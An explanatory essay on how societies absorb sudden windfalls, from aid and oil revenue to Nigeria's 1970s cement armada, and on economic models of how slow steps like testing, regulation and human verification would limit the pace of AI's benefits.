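# How societies absorb sudden windfalls, and what abrupt benefits from AI would strain

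## What absorbing a windfall means

A windfall is a large benefit, in money, goods or knowledge, that arrives faster than the recipient had planned for. A country that strikes oil receives one, and so does a region whose harvests double within a few years. Absorption means turning the windfall into lasting gains for people. Development economists have studied absorption since the 1950s, mostly in relation to foreign aid and oil revenue, and people now ask how societies would absorb benefits from artificial intelligence.

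How a society can absorb a windfall depends heavily on how long the benefit keeps. Money keeps very well. Norway pays its oil income into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, so that it can spend the money slowly. The fund held 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026), and the manager's *Key figures* put its return from 1998 to 2025 at 4.3 percent a year after inflation and costs. At that rate, money left in the fund for ten years buys about 50 percent more. Grain keeps for a season or so in a dry store. Vaccine doses expire, and Medical Xpress (2022) reported that at least 2.8 million donated Covid doses, about 0.5 percent of the donations, had expired in Africa by January 2022. A promising drug candidate can wait years for trials without spoiling, but the people it might have helped stay ill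 in the meantime.

How long a windfall can be stored determines which institution it strains. Oil money can be saved without losing value, so the hard job falls to the finance ministry and the parliament, which have to resist spending it at once. A vaccine close to its expiry date strains clinics, refrigerators and nurses within weeks. A bigger grain harvest strains warehouses, railways and whoever has promised to buy the crop, as happened during the Green Revolution. New knowledge strains the people who have to check it.

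### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the rate at which a society or institution can put a benefit to good use before extra amounts bring little or do harm. The most careful work on the idea concerns aid. Bourguignon and Sundberg (2006), in *Absorptive Capacity and Achieving the MDGs*, drew a curve, R(a), of the total return R, such as economic growth, that a country gets from aid a, measured as a share of national income. The curve rises and then flattens. They call its height aid effectiveness. Absorptive capacity relates to its slope, R′(a), which is the return from the next bit of aid. A country reaches its limit at the amount a* where R′(a*) has fallen to the lowest return that anyone will accept. The limit is therefore partly a judgement, because a donor who accepts a lower return will find more capacity in the same country.

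A country that uses its present aid badly may still be able to use more, because a low success rate does not mean that returns fall quickly as aid grows. *Aid absorption* (Haider 2018), a literature review, describes work by Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney in which projects in the least developed countries succeed less often on average, but returns there fall more slowly as aid grows.

The curve flattens because benefits need complements, other things they can't be used without, such as storage for grain or nurses for vaccines. Suppose a district has enough doses for a thousand people a day but only enough nurses for two hundred. It vaccinates two hundred, and doubling the doses would not raise that number. Nursing is the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step. Bourguignon and Sundberg sort such constraints into three groups. Some are shortages of trained people, roads or electricity.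 Others are macroeconomic. Heavy spending raises the price of non-traded goods, which are things a country cannot quickly import, such as buildings, teaching and administration. The higher costs can then shrink the country's other export industries, an effect economists call Dutch disease. The rest are institutional, and include weak accounting, procurement and courts.

The speed of a windfall matters as well as its size. In *Increased Aid Absorptive Capacity*, Renzio (2005) thought it reasonable to expect that the bigger and faster the increase in aid, the sooner returns would diminish. The measured effect looks smaller than such warnings suggest. Presbitero (2016), cited by Haider, found that public projects begun while investment was rising rapidly were only slightly less likely to succeed. Advance notice also matters. In their *Joint Statement on Dose Donations of COVID-19 Vaccines*,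 the bodies coordinating vaccine donations to Africa complained that ad hoc deliveries used up staff and cold storage that a lasting programme needed.

There is no standard way to measure absorption. The crudest method, Haider reports, divides the money a country has spent by the money donors offered, so a government that spent everything on nothing useful would still get a perfect score. Whether a country has absorbed a benefit well also depends on what the benefit is for. In a study by Temple and Van de Sijpe, which Haider also summarises, aid raised household consumption more than it raised investment. An economist looking for growth may count that as poor absorption, but higher consumption is most of what someone trying to relieve poverty wants to achieve.

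### Five ways of failing

Nigeria in the 1970s is an unusually complete example of a failure to absorb a windfall. The government had plentiful oil revenue, the army wanted barracks, and cement was short, so in late 1974 the Ministry of Defence began arranging its own imports. According to *Investing in Ghosts* (Marwah, 2011), a doctoral thesis that draws on the official inquiry, the ministry estimated that it needed 2.9 million tonnes a year but signed contracts for 16.23 million between December 1974 and June 1975. The contracts were worth over $900 million. Officials said afterwards that they had ordered so much partly because they expected many suppliers never to deliver.

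The port of Lagos could not unload 2 million tons a year of all goods together, as the English judge Lord Denning (1977), in *Trendtex Trading Corp. Ltd v. CBN*, observed. He put the orders of all government departments at 20 million tons, more than ten years' work for the port if it handled nothing else. Denning and Marwah disagree about how much cement Nigeria had imported before (2 million tons in an average year, or never more than 1 million), but on either figure the orders were absurd. The affair goes by the name of the cement armada, and it contains all five of the ways in which absorption fails:

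- Backlog: benefits wait unused. Ships at Lagos in 1975 waited 250 days on average to unload.
- Waste: people spend the benefit, or let it spoil, for little return. Some of the cement set hard in the ships' holds, according to Claims Journal (2012).
- Lapses in checking: bad items pass. At least one supplier presented shipping papers for cement, and for vessels, that had most likely never existed.
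- Crowding out: the windfall damages what people were already doing. Private builders could not get cement at a price they could afford.
- Capture: a few people take the gains. Nigerians who obtained supply contracts sold them on for up to $4 a ton, or $960,000 on a contract of the usual size.

In Nigeria each failure made the next one worse. The ministry paid a fixed $60 a ton, up to $5 above the market price, and used the fixed price as its reason for bypassing the tenders board. The easy profit attracted more people seeking contracts, and their contracts lengthened the queue of ships. The government owed a daily fee for each ship kept waiting, $4,100 in the later contracts, so ships with no cement came to Lagos to join the queue and collect it. Contractors on shore fought over cement while shiploads of it lay at anchor. Marwah's evidence that expensive cement held back housing is indirect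 but persuasive. A large Lagos maker of roofing sheets had depressed sales from 1975 to 1977, when cement was most expensive, and then an enormous boom.

The ministry turned oil revenue, which could have been saved, into cement in paper bags, which spoils, and it bought the cement faster than anyone could unload it. Marwah suggests that restraint was so hard because everyone knew the government was richer than it had been in living memory, and slowing down popular projects was politically unpalatable.

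Nigeria did eventually buy the port capacity it lacked. The American judge Pierce (1980) found in *Decor by Nikkei Intern. v. Fed. Rep. of Nigeria* that the government suspended cement imports in August 1975 and that at least 43 of the more than 70 suppliers accepted a settlement. A contractor then built a new port with ten berths on a fifteen-month deadline and finished it in October 1977. A country can therefore increase its absorptive capacity, but Nigeria's new port was finished two years after the ships arrived.

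The case is extreme and easy to overstate. Marwah's later article, *Untangling government, market, and investment failure during the Nigerian oil boom* (2020), treats the armada as one of several causes of the surge in building costs. The thesis also finds that about two thirds of the construction investment in Nigeria's official statistics never took place, because officials used contracts to pass cash to their networks. But the roads and power lines the country did build therefore took much less spending than economists had assumed, and gave a better return.

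Reducing one of the five failures can also make another worse. Stricter checks let fewer bad items through but lengthen the backlog. A government that hands a windfall straight to households may prevent officials from capturing it but still drive up prices. An institution can look excellent on one count because it is doing badly on another, so judging it on one alone makes little sense.

### Why the question comes up about AI

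Some researchers expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If they are even partly right, discoveries and cheap services will reach courts, clinics and laboratories that still work at their old pace. The research programme Antikythera calls the resulting gap an "overhang". It distinguishes AI capabilities that society struggles to adopt from discoveries AI can make that human science struggles to absorb.

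The fullest recent statement of the worry is *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026), an essay published in *Noema* in July 2026 with the support of a 23-member coalition. Weyl, Evans and White argue that people who work on AI have detailed plans for making systems more capable and aligning them with human values, but hardly any for preparing society to receive them. They call this preparation "reverse alignment", by which they mean redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. In their view, even a perfectly aligned system would underdeliver, or do serious harm, in a society unready for it.

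Weyl and colleagues foresee three failures, all taken from other scholars. "Productivity without prosperity" rests on work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who showed that broadly useful technologies deliver their benefits only after heavy investment in new skills and ways of organising work. Where that investment lags, jobs change faster than people can retrain or move. "Capacity without constraint" comes from Bullock, Hammond and Krier, who argue that AI makes monitoring cheap and concentrates discretion, which pushes bureaucracies towards central control unless rights of appeal and civil liberties keep up. This is a kind of capture in which a few people take power rather than money.

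The remaining one, "execution without verification", is a failure to check that work is correct and safe to rely on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem by comparing two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the output depends on human time and experience, and falls slowly if at all. As the gap widens, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms have a reason to deploy this unchecked work because they keep the profit while others carry much of the risk. The supply of people able to check may also shrink, because AI takes over the routine work from which juniors used to learn. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI does not solve the problem, since both may miss the same errors.

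All of this follows if verification remains limited by human time. That is the model's assumption most open to challenge, and it is much safer for a legal judgment or a long-term business plan than for work a machine can test. Catalini and colleagues themselves observe that AI caught on first where people could check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code.

The *Noema* essay gives thin support for parts of its argument. To show that preparation is neglected, Weyl and colleagues say it gets a tiny fraction of the money that goes into capability, but they give no sum. The notice for a follow-up event, RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), similarly contrasts billions in spending with almost nothing, and it cites no accounts either. The neglect may well be real, but nobody in this exchange has measured it.

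The precedents in Weyl and colleagues' paper have a different weakness: they were chosen as successful adjustments. They are the reforms of America's Progressive Era, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the early internet, India's digital identity and payment system, and Taiwan's online consultations. The paper does warn that failed identity checks in India have deprived poor people of food rations. But a list of societies that adapted cannot show how often societies fail to, or whether the new institutions made the difference. Bretton Woods also came after a depression and two world wars, so it offers little reassurance about institutions catching up.

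### What could settle it

Models, such as the one by Catalini and colleagues, are used to work out what follows from stated assumptions. They are good for studying timing and sequence. For instance, Bourguignon and Sundberg used a simulation of Ethiopia's economy to show that paying out a lot of aid early can raise the cost of reaching the same goals. But working within a model cannot establish whether its assumptions hold.

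Comparisons between countries use real outcomes, but countries differ in many ways besides their windfalls. In most of the studies Renzio surveyed, further aid becomes harmful once aid reaches somewhere between 15 and 45 percent of national income, a range too wide to guide any one government. Bourguignon and Sundberg accept the general pattern of falling returns but concede that such comparisons help little with a particular country.

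Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. In a randomised trial, researchers assign money by lot. In a natural experiment, chance or a rule decides who receives it. In both, the people who missed out show what would have happened without the money. But a grant to a few hundred households is too small to cause some of the strains of a large windfall, such as congested ports. And if a windfall raises prices for everybody, comparing recipients with their neighbours won't reveal the damage, because it affects both groups.

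Case histories like the cement armada show how one failure leads to another, which averages hide. They also overrepresent disasters, since few people study windfalls that were absorbed smoothly. None of the older evidence includes a windfall that could help absorb itself. Oil money could pay for a port, but people still had to build it and unload the ships. AI can already do some of the checking and paperwork that its own output requires, and only observing AI in use can show how much. Those observations are the most relevant evidence, but they cover only a few years, and the systems keep changing while researchers study them.

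## Economic models of how fast to spend a windfall

Most economic advice on temporary windfalls starts from the permanent income rule, under which a government spends each year only the return that the whole windfall could yield forever. Suppose a country will receive 20 a year from oil for ten years and can earn 4 percent interest abroad. The ten payments are worth about 162 today, less than their sum of 200, because most arrive in later years. Four percent of 162 is about 6.5, so the government spends 6.5 in the first year and saves the other 13.5. Interest on the savings gradually replaces the oil income. When the oil runs out, the fund holds about 162 and can pay 6.5 a year forever.

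The faster a windfall runs out, the more of it a government has to save. *Extractive revenues and government spending* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2017) compares two oil discoveries of equal value. If the oil lasts forty years, a government following the rule saves 20 percent of the revenue in the first year. If it lasts thirteen, the government saves 60 percent. In both cases the share rises to 100 percent by the end, so a law that fixes one saving rate for the whole period will be wrong most of the time. Norway follows a more cautious rule, under which the government can spend only a fixed share of what its fund already holds and doesn't count oil still in the ground. In the example above, the government would spend nothing in the first year, 0.8 in the second, and 8 a year once the oil had gone.

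The permanent income rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that the country can borrow freely at the world interest rate and has already made every domestic investment that would earn more, so it can do no better than to invest its savings abroad. The second is that living standards would stay level without the windfall, so people today have no stronger claim on it than people thirty years from now. Van der Ploeg and Venables call both assumptions bold and think neither suits a developing country.

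### Why poor countries should invest at home, but not all at once

In a poor country, a new road or power line may earn far more than 4 percent, but the government hasn't built it because foreign loans are too expensive. People today are also likely to be poorer than their grandchildren. In van der Ploeg and Venables's typical numbers, consumption grows by 3 percent a year and each 1 percent of growth makes extra spending worth 2 percent less, so an extra unit of spending is worth 6 percent less next year than this year. With another 2 percent for impatience, a government should postpone spending only if it can earn at least 8 percent by waiting. That rules out a foreign fund that pays 4 percent but not a road that returns 12 percent. So the government should let people consume somewhat more in the early years, and put most of what it saves into investment at home or paying off expensive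 debt.

But it can't do this quickly. Van der Ploeg and Venables (2010), in *Absorbing a windfall of foreign exchange*, modeled why. Oil brings in foreign currency, which buys turbines and trucks at the world price. But a power station also needs foundations, site managers and engineers, and a country has to supply most of these non-traded inputs itself. Expanding the supply takes more of the same inputs, or as they put it, "it takes teachers to produce teachers". For the first few years, supply can hardly grow, so much of the extra money goes into higher prices. The higher prices make it profitable to invest in construction and training. Capacity then catches up, and prices fall back.

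Economists track this with the real exchange rate, the price of non-traded goods relative to traded ones. In one simulation by van der Ploeg and Venables, the windfall was large enough to raise consumption by 25 percent in the long run. The price of non-traded goods jumped by 16 percent as soon as people learned of the windfall, then drifted back to where it had started, so the real exchange rate overshot its long-run level. Real consumption rose by a similar amount at once, then climbed slowly to its long-run level because people put off some spending until services were cheaper. *Absorbing a windfall of foreign exchange* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2013), which presents the journal version of the model, concludes that the permanent income rule is "seldom the optimal response".

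The usual advice is to "park" part of the money abroad until builders and teachers are available. A parking fund resembles Norway's fund, but the government intends to bring the money home. Whether the advice holds depends on how the country's industries use capital. When van der Ploeg and Venables assumed that export and non-traded industries used capital in the same way, the country did best to save abroad at first. When they assumed that only non-traded industries used capital, so much early investment was worthwhile that the country did best to draw down its foreign savings from the start. Telling a finance minister which case applies therefore requires a good deal of knowledge about the country's industries.

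A country can also adjust faster by bringing in more capital and workers from abroad. When van der Ploeg and Venables cut the home-grown share of new capital in their model from 75 to 30 percent, the economy took about half as long to adjust, although prices jumped further at the start. The Gulf states nearly removed the constraint by importing construction workers and skilled staff. Van der Ploeg and Venables point out that voters in a populous country with many people out of work would be unlikely to accept importing labor this way.

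### Dutch disease

The same rise in prices hurts exporters. It does so through the spending of the windfall and the movement of workers and capital. Suppose a factory sells shirts abroad at the world price of 10, and pays 7 in wages and 2 for cloth on each. When the government spends its oil money at home, builders and restaurants can raise their prices, because nobody can import a wall or a cooked lunch. They can then offer higher wages, which draw workers away from the factory. The factory has to match those wages but cannot charge more, since foreign buyers would go elsewhere. Once wages have risen by a fifth, each shirt costs 10.40 to make. The owner cuts production, and investors put their money into construction instead. An oil industry may also draw workers away by hiring them itself, whereas foreign aid hurts exporters only through spending.

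This may not be a disease at all, since a country that can pay for its imports with oil needs to export fewer other goods. The 2010 model contains no market failures, so in it the price jump and the shrinking factories are the efficient response to being richer, and no policy can improve on them. The survey *Natural resource wealth* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2011) argues that a government should worry only if the shrinking industries benefit the rest of the economy in ways their owners don't get paid for. The benefit usually suggested is learning. If workers and managers acquire skills by producing for export, a ten-year boom can interrupt the learning and leave the country permanently poorer.

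Much depends on how strong that learning is. Berg, Portillo and colleagues (2012), in *Public Investment in Resource-Abundant Developing Countries*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, made each year's productivity in export industries depend on the previous year's output. They assumed the effect was small and acknowledged that they had no evidence for its size. They also allowed new public capital to raise productivity in the same industries, so a windfall spent on good roads and ports could eventually reverse the damage. Unemployment also reduces the damage, because builders can hire people without taking them from factories.

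Even an efficient adjustment leaves some people worse off. In the 2010 model, the owners of export factories lose as soon as the news breaks, while anyone who already owns buildings or equipment in the non-traded industries gains. Workers earn more but also pay more for services, so they could gain or lose overall. Van der Ploeg and Venables found that a wage subsidy for the export industries would appeal to nearly everyone in the short run, because it would raise wages and protect owners, and the government could put off the taxes to pay for it. But the subsidy would also slow absorption and make the country poorer overall. They give its short-run appeal as one reason to expect governments to resist adjustment.

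### How much capital the money creates

In the models so far, each dollar of investment spending produces a dollar of capital. Lant Pritchett, then at the World Bank, challenged that assumption in *Mind your P's and Q's* (1996), where he calculated that governments in a typical developing country had created less than 50 cents of capital for each dollar they invested. A private firm that paid $100 million for a factory worth $40 million would soon be in trouble, but a ministry faces no such pressure to match cost to value. In *The tyranny of concepts* (2000), he argued that economists who measured public capital by adding up past spending had therefore been measuring the wrong thing.

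Investment efficiency is the increase in useful capital divided by the amount spent, and it may fall when a government hurries. Suppose a ministry receives a windfall of 20. If it spends everything this year at an efficiency of 0.5, it adds 10 units of capital. If it spends only 10 and takes time to choose projects properly, it might achieve an efficiency of 0.8 and add 8 units. The other 10 earns 4% interest, and next year the resulting 10.4 buys another 8.3 units at the same efficiency. By waiting, the ministry ends up with 16.3 units of capital instead of 10, and loses only the use of two units for one year.

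These numbers are assumed, and there is little real evidence on how much haste lowers efficiency. Berg and colleagues found only one usable source, an analysis of Mexican data from 1980 to 1994, in which efficiency fell from 0.5 to 0.35 once investment passed 1.6 times its average. The same analysis found no such drop in Colombia. When Berg and colleagues put the Mexican figures into their model, they made efficiency drop abruptly at that threshold for all of a government's spending, not only the excess. Oddly, a government in the model that spends twice its usual amount therefore builds less than one that stops just short of 1.6 times.

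A smooth decline in efficiency is more plausible. Van der Ploeg (2012), in *Bottlenecks in Ramping Up Public Investment*, assumed one and set its steepness so that low-income countries would have an efficiency of 0.47 at their present rate of investment. In his model, doubling the rate at which they build cuts efficiency to 0.31, so building twice as much costs about three times as much. But the 0.47 is the average score of 40 countries on an index of how well they select, carry out and evaluate projects. Treating that score as the share of money that turns into capital is a big assumption, and the 0.31 comes from the assumed curve, not from observing any country that sped up its investment.

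Berg and colleagues applied their model to a bloc of six central African countries whose combined oil output was due to fall by about three quarters between 2012 and 2030. They compared a government that saved the whole windfall abroad with one that invested all of it at home. Saving raised consumption permanently by 5.2 percent. Investing raised it by 4.3 percent at the peak, but the benefit came sooner, and on balance households were slightly better off than under saving. Without the drop in efficiency, investing was much better than saving. When Berg and colleagues reduced the return on public capital from 13.4 to 2.7 percent a year, investing was much worse. By 2040 it had raised consumption by 0.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for saving.

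The choice between the two plans therefore depends mostly on the return on public capital, which economists know poorly. Evidence from low-income countries is a reason to be cautious about high estimates. In *Public Investment as an Engine of Growth*, Warner (2014) examined large, sustained public investment drives in these countries and found only a weak link with growth in the year of the spending and little sign of a lasting gain.

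Roads and schools also need upkeep after the oil runs out. In the central African simulation, a government that had invested the whole windfall later had to cut its payments to households from 2.7 to 0.9 percent of national income, or raise the consumption tax from 18 to 21 percent, to maintain what it had built. Berg and colleagues preferred a mixture, in which the government saves half the windfall, raises investment by 60 percent at first, and then lets it settle at 26 percent above the old level. Interest on the fund helps to pay for repairs, and consumption stays 4.7 percent higher permanently.

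In VoxEU's *Public investment efficiency and growth*, Berg and several co-authors argued against concluding that badly run governments should invest less. A country that has always wasted half its investment budget has half the roads its accounts suggest. Another $100 builds only $50 worth of road, but roads are so scarce that each one is worth about twice as much. Under the standard assumption about how capital contributes to output, the two effects cancel exactly, so inefficient countries gain as much from an extra dollar as efficient ones. Across 54 countries, Berg and the co-authors found no significant relation between efficiency scores and the effect of public capital on income. Marwah's evidence from Nigeria fits this reasoning, since officials there built less than they recorded but the roads they did build brought good returns.

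The argument applies to permanently low efficiency but not to a fall in efficiency during a spending surge, because the existing roads were built at the old efficiency and are no scarcer than before. A poor record is therefore a weak reason for a government to refuse to invest a windfall. The risk that efficiency will fall further is a better reason to avoid rushing.

### When rival groups want the money

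The patient ministry did well because its 10 was still in the bank a year later, but savings don't always last. Nigeria's oil savings fell from $30 billion in 2008 to nothing by 2011, with most of the withdrawals unaccounted for, according to van der Ploeg and Venables. Private borrowing can also offset a government's saving. Kazakhstan's government saved about two thirds of its oil and gas revenue between 2004 and 2008 and built up around $50 billion. Over the same years, private borrowers increased their foreign debt by about $30 billion, and much of it financed a property boom that later collapsed.

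In *The Voracity Effect*, Tornell and Lane (1999) explained why a windfall could reduce growth. They modeled a country with weak legal and political institutions, where several powerful groups can draw on the same public wealth. When the country's income rises, these groups increase what they take by even more.

Suppose three groups share a pool that earns 10 percent a year, and each can also move money into a private account that earns 4 percent. A group will leave money in the pool only if the pool still grows by at least 4 percent after the other two groups' withdrawals. That holds when each group withdraws 3 percent a year, for a total of 9 percent, so the pool grows by 1 percent. If a boom raises the pool's return to 12 percent, each group can withdraw 4 percent before the others prefer their private accounts. Total withdrawals then rise by three points to 12 percent, while the return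 has risen by only two, so the pool stops growing.

Each group in this example is acting sensibly, since the others will take whatever it leaves behind. With six groups instead of three, the same boom would slow the pool's growth only from 2.8 to 2.4 percent. Lane and Tornell likewise found that spreading power more widely raised growth and softened the response to windfalls.

Van der Ploeg and Venables object that the result holds only if the boom raises the rate of return on the common wealth. Higher oil prices may add money to the pool without making the rest of it more productive, in which case this reason for extra taking disappears. They still accept the more ordinary problem that every province asks for too much, because a province that wants a stadium gets all of it and pays a small part of the cost. A strong finance ministry can refuse these requests if it controls the revenue and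 has political support.

In a model by the economists Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, which van der Ploeg and Venables summarise, a windfall does damage by drawing talented people away from production. A fixed number of entrepreneurs can either produce something or compete for a share of the windfall. Suppose there are ten entrepreneurs, each of whom can earn 10 by producing, and 20 of oil money to compete for. Two of them will compete for it, since they also get 10 each that way. National income is 80 from production plus 20 from oil, or 100. If the oil money grows to 50, five people compete for it and production falls to 50, so national income is still 100 despite the extra oil. If production also benefits other people, for example by training workers, the country ends up poorer.

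Institutions affect the result by determining how much of the money can be grabbed. If courts and auditors protect all but 10 of the 50, only one entrepreneur gives up production, and national income is 140. In this model, the quality of institutions when the money arrives therefore matters more than the size of the windfall. But the model treats the strength of courts and auditors as fixed, so it leaves out how oil money can weaken them over time.

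### Benefits other than money

Van der Ploeg and Venables thought their approach to absorption would suit a wider range of shocks than foreign currency, and its central idea does apply well to other cases. A hospital, for example, needs experienced nurses to train new ones. One difference is that many hospitals, courts and universities don't set prices freely, and where they can't charge more, shortages lead to queues.

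The permanent income rule applies poorly to windfalls other than money. It is a rule for spreading out the use of something that gets used up and earns interest until then. Vaccine doses get used up but earn nothing in a refrigerator. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine doesn't get used up at all, so holding it back saves nothing for future generations. The only argument for delay that still applies is the one behind the parking fund, that a clinic or regulator may do better work if it has time to prepare. Parking oil money during that time lowers its return for a few years, but delaying an effective drug leaves patients with illness they could have avoided.

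The Dutch disease model partly applies to knowledge that arrives free. Such knowledge brings in no foreign currency for a government to spend, so exporters need not face higher costs. But putting it to use may still draw workers from other jobs. If a well-funded vaccination campaign hires nurses away from maternity wards, the wards shrink for the same reason as the shirt factory. The political models apply wherever somebody can control access to a benefit. Nigerian contractors could resell a permit to supply cement, and a company can charge for a patented drug, but anyone can use a published proof.

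## Models and forecasts of how far slow steps would delay AI's benefits

Most discoveries help people only after further work, such as testing, approval, construction or training. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to get from an idea to ordinary use, with three years of research and seven of testing, approval and training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the research takes 0.3 years and the whole project still takes 7.3. Even instant research would only cut the total to 7 years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the parts that stay slow limit the speed of the whole, however fast the other parts become.

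*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to a three-year project. The project has 24 months of thinking, analysis and writing and 12 months in the laboratory, including 3 months of biological waiting that no machine can shorten. If AI makes everything else twice as fast, roughly what Hebenstreit and colleagues thought the systems of 2025 could do, the project takes 19.5 months. If future AI makes the thinking, analysis and writing 100 times faster and the remaining laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, 3 of them waiting. If the laboratory work doesn't speed up at all, the project takes 12.2 months, nearly all of it in the laboratory.

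The large speed-ups are the weakest part of this calculation. Hebenstreit and colleagues took them from the upper end of 20 reported figures, many of which describe a single task under good conditions. They also consulted eight senior researchers, whose projects had lasted six years on average. Seven thought the speed-up for running experiments was too high, and one pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes time. All eight thought the scientific community's capacity to take up new tools would be at least a moderate limit. The project also ends with a published paper, so the calculation leaves out the years of clinical trials that a drug then needs.

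### Queues

The chain calculation gives the delay before the first benefits arrive, not the rate at which later ones follow. If faster research also produces ten times as many treatments, ten times as many could reach patients each year once the first have arrived. But testers and regulators would have ten times as much work, and treatments would be delayed if they couldn't keep up.

In the simplest model of a queue, files arrive at random, take varying amounts of time, and go through an office one by one. The average time a file spends there, including the wait, is 1/(capacity − arrivals). An office that can handle 100 files a week and receives 80 keeps each one for an average of 0.05 weeks, or about two working hours. If it receives 99, the average is a week. The workload is about a quarter higher but the delay is twenty times longer, because an office with almost no slack takes a long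 time to clear the backlog from a busy day.

When 150 files arrive each week, the office's backlog grows by 50 a week, or about 2,600 a year, and a file that arrives at the end of the year waits six months. If arrivals then fall back to 80 a week, the office clears only 20 old files a week and needs two and a half years to eliminate the backlog.

When an office is near its limit, a little extra capacity can greatly reduce delays. If 99 files arrive each week and the office hires enough people to handle 110, the average time falls from a week to about half a day. Real offices can also take the most valuable files first, so that a long backlog consists mostly of files that matter little. But sorting files also requires some checking, and applicants have an incentive to make weak files look strong.

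### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have applied similar reasoning to entire economies. In the 1960s William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. As factories improve, more of a country's spending and work goes to the activities that haven't sped up, and their slow progress increasingly determines overall growth.

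In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as machines taking over more and more tasks. They found that the remaining tasks could hold growth back however good the machines became, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on these weak links. They asked how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some set of tasks. The answer depends on s, the share of national income that now goes to those tasks, and on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and perfect automation multiplies output by

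(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same result as a chain of steps. Perfecting tasks that make up 30 percent of the economy multiplies output by 1/0.7, or 1.43, just as cutting three years from a ten-year project makes it 1.43 times as fast.

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so perfecting it would raise output by only about 2 percent. For a more extreme case, Jones and Tonetti supposed that AI could perfectly do half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of national income. Using their preferred σ of 0.3, they calculated that output would rise by 18 percent. At σ = 0.5 it would rise by 50 percent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the gain would be larger if many displaced workers became, for example, nurses or builders.

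Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, in a model where automation and research speed each other up. They first assumed that machines would keep improving at the pace seen across American private business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at steady growth. They then assumed that machines everywhere would improve as quickly as in the computer industry. In that simulation, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assumed to be half a percent a year. If machines can do everything, incomes in the model become infinite before 2060.

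Historical data only loosely constrain these simulations. To estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". From its answers, they calculated that machines in private business had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved ChatGPT's estimates, the figure fell to 0.1.

The conclusion about timing is more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from the formula whenever tasks are complements. At σ = 0.5, perfecting half the economy doubles output, perfecting 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and perfecting 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred, so most of the gain comes at the end. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much. He adds that harm may come sooner than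 benefits, because a useful product needs every step to work, while someone who wants to break the financial system may need AI to be superhuman only at hacking.

### Human checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues argue that human verification is the task that stays scarce. Their model tests whether AI can do each task for less than a person's wage, and whether a person can check the result for less than the check is worth. They write the cost of checking as w × t/S, where w is the checker's pay, t is the time before mistakes show, and S is the checker's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a faulty line of code or years for a bad investment. Experienced checkers can spot mistakes earlier, which lowers the cost, though their pay may rise faster than their speed.

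Suppose an AI system writes an engineering report for $5, and an expert needs four hours at $200 an hour to check it. If errors cost the engineering firm an average of $500 per report, the firm will skip the $800 check. If the law also makes the firm pay its customers' losses, which average $3,000 per report, checking becomes cheaper. So the amount of checking depends on who pays for mistakes as well as on how many experts there are.

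The model can't show how large the human share of checking will be, because it defines human verification as whatever checking machines can't measure. When a machine becomes able to measure something, such as whether a program passes a test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as ordinary machine work. They also write that verification strictly caps the value AI can create, but their production equation lets checked AI work partly make up for scarce human judgment. If the two had equal weight, four times as much checked AI work would double the economy's effective labor without any more human judgment. Jones and Tonetti make much stricter assumptions.

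### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known argument that slow steps won't hold progress back for long is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025). They start from the number of AI "researchers" that the world's computers could run. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit could do about ten times as much work as a year before, so the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent for human research effort. Once AI can match the research of all humans together, total research effort will therefore grow at something like the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely reach that point within two decades, and possibly within one.

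Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the rate of progress, because the easy discoveries are made first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, where the largest AI training runs have stopped growing, effort still rises fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold over the decade.

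MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that thinking alone isn't enough. High-energy physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments, and a trial on patients can't run at the speed of a computer. To allow for this, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. But this allowance is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In a strict weak-link model, no amount of extra thinking can replace them.

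MacAskill and Moorhouse reply first that a vast amount of thought would make experiments much better, because researchers could plan each one meticulously, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. This is plausible, though the improvement will vary by field. They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be right as a count of discoveries, but patients would still need drugs, completed trials and nurses, so the benefits most people care about could take a long time to arrive.

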